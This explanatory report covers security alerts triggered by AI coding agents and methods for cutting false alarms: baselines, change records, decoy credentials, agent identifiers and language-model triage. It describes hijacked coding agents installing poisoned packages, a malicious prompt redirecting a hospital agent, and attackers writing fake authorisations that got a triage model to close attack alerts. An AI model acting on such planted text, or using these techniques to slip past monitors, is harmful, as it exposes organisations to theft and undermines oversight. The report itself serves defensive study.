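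Departures from a regular pattern are also informative. A backup account that logs in from a laptop at noon deserves attention even if it reads only one file. Older automation often has its own account, whereas a coding agent usually shares its developer's. Fishbein points out that suspicious activity the user didn't know about used to suggest that an intruder had taken over the machine. Analysts now have to check first whether an AI tool did it.

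Older automated jobs also vary somewhat. A scanner receives new checks, and a configuration tool behaves differently when an administrator changes the configuration. Software builds are probably the most like agents, since any code change can bring in a new package or produce a program that no sensor has recorded before. But a defender can usually trace these changes to a recorded edit or update. An agent can change its behaviour because of an error message or a sentence on a web page, neither of which appears in the change log.

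An AI product can also contain ordinary automation that follows fixed steps. At several of Intezer's customers, the genuine installer for Anthropic's Claude Desktop triggered a rule named "Ransomware Operations detected". An installer is digitally signed and performs much the same steps on every machine, so a defender who has checked it once can apply the result everywhere.

### What the vendors did not count

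No vendor gives the total number of harmless agent sessions, including those that triggered no alerts, so none of these figures can be turned into a false-positive rate. Fishbein's 68,700 noise alerts would mean 0.07 alerts per session if they came from a million sessions, and 0.0007 if they came from a hundred million. The 94.1% is a share of alerts, so it can't be used as $P(e\mid B)$ in the likelihood ratio.

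The labels also come from the vendors. Fishbein classed 94.1% of the AI-related alerts as noise, but Intezer's automated system had classed only 79.8% of the same alerts as benign. At least 14% of the alerts therefore received a benign label in the study and a more serious one in production. Fishbein's later review may well be more accurate, but no outside analyst checked a sample. If 0.1% of the alerts she classed as noise were really attacks, there would be about 69 attacks in addition to the roughly 15 she counted.

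Alert data omits attacks that triggered no alert, and some attackers work through coding agents. The September edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes an intruder who hijacked a coding assistant's session on a developer's computer. The assistant recommended a software package that the intruder had poisoned, and installing it led to a worm in about 100 of the company's code repositories. Coding agents routinely install packages, so a detection rule might have had little to flag at that point.

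Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an attacker who used Cursor and about a dozen agents inside a customer's network to write malware and test it against security products. Sophos could document the agents' role because the attacker left the development software on a machine that Sophos could examine. Without that software, investigators might have found the ransomware but not the agents that helped build it.

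All these companies sell security products or services. Intezer sells automated alert sorting, which Tevet's *Introducing Intezer Forensic AI SOC* promotes as a remedy for overwhelmed analysts, so a finding that most alerts are noise suits the company. SentinelOne has an interest in the opposite complaint, that existing tools miss too much. In *SentinelOne's Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is 'Flying Blind'* (Alspach, 2026), the company's product chief says that conventional endpoint tools can't monitor agents that work inside AI platforms. That may be true of an agent's messages and internal tool calls, but Sophos was able to detect and block commands that Claude Code, Codex and Cursor ran on Windows.

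## Methods for controlling false positives

Analysts could explain many of the false alarms in Sophos' and Intezer's records with one more fact, such as which job ran the command or whether someone had approved it. Defenders can give scoring software that fact in advance in several ways. Each has a similar drawback, which is that an intruder who takes over a trusted job inherits some of that trust.

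Many of the available measurements come from a single simulated company in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026). The company has 200 people, 23 services and 415,040 log events a day, and is modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. Its logs are complete, and it faces about 35 attacks a day, far more than a real company of that size would. The results are useful for comparing methods, but they don't predict how many alarms would be true on a real network.

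### A separate identity and baseline for each job

If every job has its own account or container, the software can link each event to the job that caused it and learn that job's usual programs, files, destinations, running times and data volumes. *A Security Monitoring Framework For Virtualization Based HEP Infrastructures* (2017) describes an early version of this approach at a test site for ALICE, a particle physics experiment. Its designers ran one job per container to make jobs easier to trace, and recorded the logs, system calls and resource use of normal jobs.

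The baseline has to account for the time of day. In Canale's simulation, baselines that ignored the hour raised alerts for nightly backups and missed 12 of 14 attacks that copied unusual amounts of data between sites. Canale then added baselines for each account, database table and hour, and for each copying route. These found 29 of the 39 high-volume thefts that the other methods had missed, with no extra false alarms. But Canale designed these baselines after seeing which attacks had escaped detection, so they would probably do less well on new attacks.

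Baselines work badly for jobs whose behaviour varies. *Intrusion Detection System for Applications using Linux Containers* (2016) describes a detector that learned the system calls of a database in a container. It caught all the test attacks but had a false-positive rate of about 2%, partly because the same workload did not always produce the same system calls. Coding agents vary far more than a database does. Darktrace, a security vendor, relays advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to give agents their own identities instead of letting them share human or service accounts. Separate identities keep an agent's behaviour out of the developer's baseline, though they don't make the agent predictable.

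Separate identities also need an accurate table linking them. When Canale removed the table showing which device belonged to whom, each person's account and laptop became unrelated entities, and false alarms rose by 64%.

### Scheduler, deployment and change records

A job may depart from its baseline because someone changed it. The software can check this by matching telemetry to the scheduler's record of where each job ran, the deployment system's list of released versions, and staff's change-approval tickets. For example, if a build logs in to a server it has never used, but a deployment record names that build, server and hour, the login should add few or no points to the risk score.

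Loose matching makes the records easy to exploit. If the software checks only the time, and the company has a four-hour maintenance window every night, an intruder who acts at a random time has a one in six chance of falling inside the window, and one who can read the change calendar can wait for it to open.

The software also has to look up each record in the system that issued it. In Canale's tests, a simulated attacker got a language model to close alerts by writing a ticket number into a justification field, or by describing a debugger as authorised for an urgent fix. A lookup would have shown whether the ticket existed and which machine it covered.

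There is little evidence that consulting records removes many false alarms by itself. Canale's correlation rules could check the on-call schedule, device inventory and build registry, yet they raised 4,310 false alarms a day. Simple patterns without those lookups raised 4,640, only 8% more. The comparison is rough because the two sets of rules also differ in other ways.

Coding agents rarely leave a suitable record because developers don't usually open a ticket before asking an agent to fix something. The closest substitute is the harness's log of the conversation.

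### Comparison with peer jobs

Peer comparison is useful for unrecorded changes and for new jobs with no history. If 48 of 50 build jobs contact a new address on the same morning, the likely explanation is a shared update, but if only one does, an analyst should look at it.

Canale applied a related idea to detection rules, giving less weight to those that fire often. A signal of strength $s$, from a rule that fires $f$ times a day, gets the weight

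$$w = \frac{s}{1+f/10}$$

The discount cuts a rule that fires 90 times a day to a tenth of its strength. With this discount, the system raised 30 false alarms a day, compared with 290 under a milder one, and still found 62% of attacks.

Grouping related processes so that an analyst can review them together can also reduce the number of decisions. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (2026) tested the NodLink detector in an industrial setting, where a false-positive rate of 18.5% meant 39,830 false alarms. Grouping produced about a third as many groups as false alarms. At that ratio, some 13,000 groups would remain, so grouping cannot make a detector usable when it is wrong this often.

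The method fails when an attack reaches all the peers at once, for example through a poisoned package that every build downloads. It also fails when the warning sign becomes common for harmless reasons. In Canale's simulation, the system found 70% of attacks that used new malicious programs. When staff installed 300 new harmless programs a day, it found only 5%, because the rule for new programs fired so often that it lost nearly all its weight. Coding agents, which compile new programs all the time, could have the same effect.

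### Exceptions with an expiry date

Once an analyst has checked a false alarm, an exception can stop the same alarm from coming back. A narrow one might look like this:

```
job:      nightly-backup (account svc-backup)
action:   read /etc/shadow
target:   db01, db02
expires:  90 days after approval
```

An intruder who steals the backup account could still hide a read of `/etc/shadow` on those two servers, but the exception would not hide a login from a laptop or a read on any other server. When the exception expires, someone has to check that the job still exists and still needs the access. A company with 500 such exceptions would have to review five or six a day.

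Canale tested a broader kind of exception, in which the software spent 12 hours learning which rules fired on which entities during harmless activity, then ignored those combinations. False alarms fell from 4,310 to 62 a day, while the share of attacks detected fell from 69% to 60%. If an attack had already been under way during those 12 hours, the software could have learned to ignore the rules it triggered.

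The tuned rules found 85% of attacks of the types that existed when Canale tuned them, but only 22% of attacks from ten types written later. The exceptions may not be the main cause of this drop, since the rules were written with the earlier attacks in mind. Still, a security team that tests its exceptions only on attacks it already knows will probably overestimate how safe those exceptions are.

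### Should known agents be exempt?

Narrow exceptions work better for a backup job than for a coding agent, which may choose a different action and target in the next session. Defenders may be tempted to exempt the agent itself, so that rules ignore every process that `claude.exe` or `cursor.exe` starts.

The case for tuning detection rules for known agents is that analysts cannot keep up with the alerts, since nearly all the AI-related ones that Intezer counted were noise. Sophos expects to tune some of its rules this way and has already adjusted one. That rule is more than five years old and detects a way of formatting text in PowerShell that attackers used to disguise commands, but agents now write PowerShell in a similar style.

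One argument against exempting AI agent processes is that some actions are dangerous whoever performs them. A hijacked Claude Code still runs as `claude.exe`, so an exemption would cover credential theft as well as ordinary work. The Hacker News argues that an agent should not get blanket access to stored credentials just because it runs under a trusted user's account.

Casework gives the second argument some support. Sophos reviewed 86 cases from its response service that staff had tagged for AI involvement between July 2025 and June 2026. It confirmed 34 as adversarial and found that 25 were harmless developer tools. The other 27 mentioned AI only incidentally. A rule that dismissed such cases as developer noise would have missed 34 attacks to avoid work on 25 false alarms. However, these cases had already reached responders, so the proportions don't apply to ordinary alerts. Sophos' adversarial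 category also includes more than attacks by agents.

Sophos's position varies by rule, and The Hacker News describes a similar compromise. Defenders would relax execution rules for a known agent, based on its parent process, its working folder or the reputation of the site it downloads from. Rules about credentials would still trigger alerts.

In Sophos' telemetry, credential access caused more than half of the blocking hits, so relaxing other rules would still leave most of the interruptions to agents' work. It would do more to reduce the silent hits that feed a risk score, because execution, evasion and contact with outside servers together made up 83.6% of those, although defenders could not safely relax all such rules.

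Another compromise is to score agent-likeness and harm separately. Suppose harmless coding agents cause 60 of 100 alerts about stolen browser passwords, a hijacked coding agent causes one, and people and scripts cause the other 39. The table compares three policies, assuming an analyst needs 20 minutes per alert and a developer needs one minute to say whether they asked for the action.

| Policy | Work | Hijacked agent |
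|---|---|---|
| Analysts check everything | 2,000 minutes | Can be found |
| Exempt coding agents | 780 minutes | Missed |
| Keep the harm score; use agent-likeness to send agent alerts to the developer | 841 minutes | Found if the developer answers correctly |

The separate scores save nearly as much time as the exemption and still leave a chance of finding the hijacked agent, but they do not make the harm score more accurate. All 61 agent sessions would have the same two values, and only the developer's answer would distinguish them. That answer is unreliable if the agent runs without permission prompts, because the developer may not know what it did. The Hacker News recommends that administrators disable that mode.

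### Corroboration from independent kinds of event

A defender can also require two different kinds of evidence before raising an alarm, such as an unusual login and an unusual file access. Canale combined signals with a "noisy-OR", which treats each weight as a chance that the entity is compromised:

$$r_{\text{new}} = 1-(1-r)(1-w)$$

Canale's system raised an alert when the risk reached 0.7 and either at least two signals agreed or one had a weight of 0.5. Two signals with a weight of 0.5 each give a risk of 0.75, which is enough for an alert. The signals have to be of different kinds because the formula assumes they are independent. Ten retries with a weight of 0.2 each would give a risk of 0.89 if each counted as a separate signal.

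In the simulation, the tuned rules raised 62 false alarms a day. Combining their signals with behavioural baselines reduced this to 11 and raised the share of attacks found from 60% to 63%. For attacks that crossed several systems, adding a graph of the links between people, devices and services raised the share found from 62% to 81%, at a limit of ten false alarms a day.

These gains depend on having several sources. Canale also tested the methods on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a red team had attacked the network. With only one kind of log and no tables linking identities, the methods found red-team activity just once within a limit of 100 false alarms a day.

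An innocent agent can produce several kinds of suspicious events in one task. Jon Baker of the security company AttackIQ suggests in IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent* that defenders look at what happened before and after an attempted access. After an agent reads a password, a login to an unrelated machine is stronger evidence of an attack than a second read of the same password by another method.

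### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a password or key that opens nothing useful, so no job needs to use it. The alarm should go off when someone tries to log in with it, not when a backup reads the file that contains it.

Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested decoys on small language models that attacked a mock service holding private records. In the first test, the service had a real leaked key and decoys elsewhere. The agent took the real key in six requests and never touched a decoy. Ghifiardi then put a decoy key where the real one had been.

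| Condition (20 sessions each) | Agent exported the records | Defender cut off the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Real key leaked | 20 | 0 |
| Leak closed | 0 | 0 |
| Leak closed and replaced by a decoy key | 0 | 19 |

Closing the leak prevented the theft, and the decoy added a way to detect attempts. The task specified where the agent should look, so an attacker who had to search might find the decoy less often. Some attackers also avoid decoys on purpose. *Say Shibboleth* mentions an earlier experiment whose designers let attack agents skip machines the agents suspected were honeypots.

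Legitimate agents can also trigger decoys. In one of Ghifiardi's later tests, an agent that had the correct key in its instructions found the decoy, used it instead and lost access. In another, the legitimate agent saw the decoy and left it alone. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a triggered decoy is less conclusive evidence of an attacker where legitimate agents run.

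Better placement of decoy credentials can reduce false positives. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a prototype that keeps an agent's real credentials in the software that runs its tools and puts only decoys in the text the model can read. The agent's tools still work, and a decoy in the agent's output suggests someone has asked it to reveal secrets. The prototype does not cover credentials that an agent passes directly to a tool, as agents commonly do.

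### Verifiable agent identifiers

The methods so far assume that the defender knows which agent or job is acting. That is often untrue when the agent belongs to another organisation. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose that agents carry verifiable identifiers, starting with those that contact critical infrastructure such as hospitals and banks. The scheme has three parts:

- **An identifier** that stays with one agent over time and across organisations, and that the receiving service can check cryptographically.
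- **Metadata** describing the agent's model, its permitted actions, who is responsible for it, and any agents that it started or that started it.
- **A registry** that issues and revokes identifiers, so that a service can check whether one is still valid.

In one fictional example, a hospital's agent submits insurance claims. The insurer checks the agent's signed token against a registry and sees that the agent may only submit claims. When the agent also requests a patient's past insurance records, the insurer blocks it, warns other healthcare organisations and contacts the hospital, which finds that a malicious prompt had hijacked the agent.

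Identifiers would help a risk score by letting the defender keep a baseline for each outside agent, compare its actions with its declared permissions, and link its activity across organisations. A missing or invalid identifier would also be informative, at least once most legitimate agents carried one. This is still a proposal, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues report no measurements of its effect on false alarms.

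An agent with a valid identifier may still be under an attacker's control. The hospital's agent had a valid token throughout, because hijacking changed the agent's goal without changing its token. If hijacked and honest agents of the same kind both present valid tokens, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the token adds nothing to the log-odds of a hijacking.

In the example, the insurer noticed because the agent exceeded its permissions. If the malicious prompt had told it to submit false claims, every request would have been within its permissions. Current schemes verify who issued or operates an agent better than they verify its running code, tools and behaviour. Attackers may also steal tokens or change identifiers often, and an agent that works through an ordinary web browser may have no way to present an identifier.

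### Triage by AI models

Security teams also use AI models to decide which alerts need human review. Older systems learned to do this from analysts' past decisions. *CORTEX* (2025) describes one, AACT, that closes harmless alerts and passes critical ones to analysts. A language model can also read an alert with its surrounding events and explain its verdict. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a controlled test in which analysts with AI assistance investigated more accurately and finished 45% to 61% faster.

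The model needs prepared input. When Boboila and colleagues gave models raw security logs, the best one could process only about a quarter of them as they arrived, with 3.8% precision. Sun and colleagues found that models tend to label harmless but uncommon behaviour as malicious, so their system gives the model a profile of normal activity.

Canale gave two Gemini models alerts that earlier stages had filtered. The models cut false alarms from about 33 a day to about three, but they also closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that those stages had detected. Roughly speaking, a true alert was seven times as likely as a false one to stay open. That adds 2.8 to the base-2 log-odds, which is useful but far less than the 13.3 that the company with one hostile session in ten million still needed.

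Attackers can also write text for the model to read. In Canale's tests, an attacker who could see the verdict and try again got the weaker model to close 56% of the remaining attack alerts within eight attempts. The successful text gave plausible explanations, such as a false authorisation for an urgent fix, and contained no orders to the model.

Canale limited in advance which alerts the model could close. Fixed rules sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and the model could close the others only if it stated a confidence of at least 90%. In three simulated companies, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts whatever the model decided. The stronger model reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day and dismissed none of the other 25 attacks, but it dismissed four attacks in three new simulated companies. The whole system also found only 17% of attacks of types it had not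 been tuned on, and triage cannot recover an attack that never produced an alert.

#### APTInvestBench

A model that investigates an alert should also be able to support its conclusion with log records. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 370 cases built from 56 reconstructed attacks and 16.4 million log records. Each case gives the model three leads, one from the attack and two from harmless activity. The model searches the logs and writes a report that cites individual records. Each attack appears under up to seven conditions, including complete logs, endpoint logs only, and logs with some records deleted.

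For each of the attacker's actions, a fixed rule specifies which combinations of records are sufficient proof. For instance, one record might show that process 4312 created a file, and another that process 4312 was a web server. Neither record alone proves that the web server created the file.

The main tests used ten of the 56 attacks. Across eleven models, the searches returned sufficient evidence for 44.3% of the actions that could be proven from the logs, but the reports cited sufficient evidence for only 25.0%.

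Wang and colleagues measured how coverage changed when the models had only endpoint logs instead of complete logs. Among actions that could be proved under both conditions, coverage fell slightly, from 27.5% to 25.9%. However, 35.5% of the actions that the reports had covered with complete logs no longer had sufficient citations. For every 1,000 actions provable under both conditions, the reports lost about 98 of the 275 they had covered and gained about 82 others.

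In 72.7% of the losses, the model's searches no longer returned the evidence, although it was still in the logs. In one case, the model queried an unavailable web server log and never found the endpoint records that would have proved the same action. In the other 27.3% of losses, the searches returned the evidence, but the report left it out.

Every case in the benchmark contains an attack, so it doesn't measure false alarms. It is still relevant to triage because, when a defender changes which logs are collected, the model may miss steps it used to prove even if its total score stays the same. A report that omits the decisive step could lead an analyst to close a true alert.

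### Responses graded by score

A false alarm does less damage if the response is mild and easy to reverse. A low score might only add a log entry. A higher score could prompt a question to the job's owner or pause access to one credential, and a very high score could suspend the session. Permanent steps such as deleting an account would need a person's approval.

Ghifiardi's system blocked a client for 15 minutes after it used a decoy key. In a separate cloud test, the first refused request came within 0.3 seconds of a login to a decoy server, while another client completed all 100 of its requests without interruption. This is one observation on a small test system, but it shows that a response can be fast and limited to one client. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes sending a confirmed attacker's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. That would protect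 the real data, but a legitimate client sent there by mistake might not notice that its work wasn't reaching the real application.

Boboila and colleagues point out that an attacker with a stolen password can return as soon as the defender lifts a temporary block, but leaving the block in place keeps disrupting legitimate work. Some permanent remedies are unsafe to automate. For example, resetting the main administrator password of a Windows network can break services and scheduled tasks that store it. There may be many of these, and nobody can reliably list them all beforehand.

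Canale compared automatic containment with having a person review every alert. Automatic containment stopped 17 attacks in a median of 8.9 minutes and required six reviews a day. Reviewing every alert stopped 32 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes and required 76 reviews a day. Two of the 16 automatic actions each day affected harmless activity. On a real network with far fewer attacks, most automatic actions could be mistakes, so defenders should choose responses that do little harm when mistaken.

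### Four sessions under the same controls

The next two tables apply job baselines, change records and a decoy to four sessions. The points are invented, and the alarm goes off at 100. "Usual" means the job's baseline includes the event, and "on record" means an approved change covers it. In both cases, the event stays in the log but adds no points once the relevant control is on.

| Event | Points | Nightly backup | Software build | Coding agent | Hostile agent |
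|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads stored credentials | 40 | Usual | On record | Unexplained | Unexplained |
| Downloads a program | 20 | – | Usual | Usual | – |
| Starts a new program | 30 | – | On record | Usual | – |
| Logs in to another machine | 30 | Usual | On record | On record | Unexplained |
| Sends a large amount of data | 40 | Usual | – | – | – |

The build is deploying to a new server, so it needs a new key. The coding agent is working on a ticket that names the machine it logs in to. The hostile agent has a stolen password and does as little as possible. It later tries a decoy password, which adds 100 points to the risk score.

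| Session | No controls | Job baselines | Baselines and change records | All three, with the decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly backup | 110 (alarm) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Software build | 120 (alarm) | 100 (alarm) | 0 | 0 |
| Coding agent | 120 (alarm) | 70 | 40 | 40 |
| Hostile agent | 70 | 70 | 70 | 170 (alarm) |

Without controls, all three harmless sessions raise an alarm and the hostile one doesn't. The baseline clears the backup and the coding agent, but clearing the build requires the change record. The decoy exposes the hostile agent.

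Even without the decoy, the first two controls would let the defender lower the threshold. With both in place, no harmless session scores above 40, so a threshold of 60 would catch the hostile agent, which scores 70. With baselines alone, the coding agent and the hostile agent both score 70, and no threshold can separate them. If the coding agent took the bait, as one of Ghifiardi's did, it would score 140 and raise a false alarm.

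Now suppose an attacker has poisoned a package the build uses. The hijacked build reads the same key, starts the approved program and logs in to the approved server, but the package also sends the key to the attacker in a short message that matches no rule. The hijacked build's score goes from 120 to 100 to 0, just like the legitimate build's, so it doesn't raise the alarm it would have raised without the controls.

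The controls still help if the hijacked build goes beyond its usual work. Reading a second set of credentials and logging in to a machine that the change record doesn't name would add 70 points, enough to cross the lower threshold. A decoy could also catch it, but an attacker who already has a working deployment key has little reason to try another. The defender can limit that key to connections from the build server, so a stolen copy won't work elsewhere, and add a rule for any new address the build contacts.
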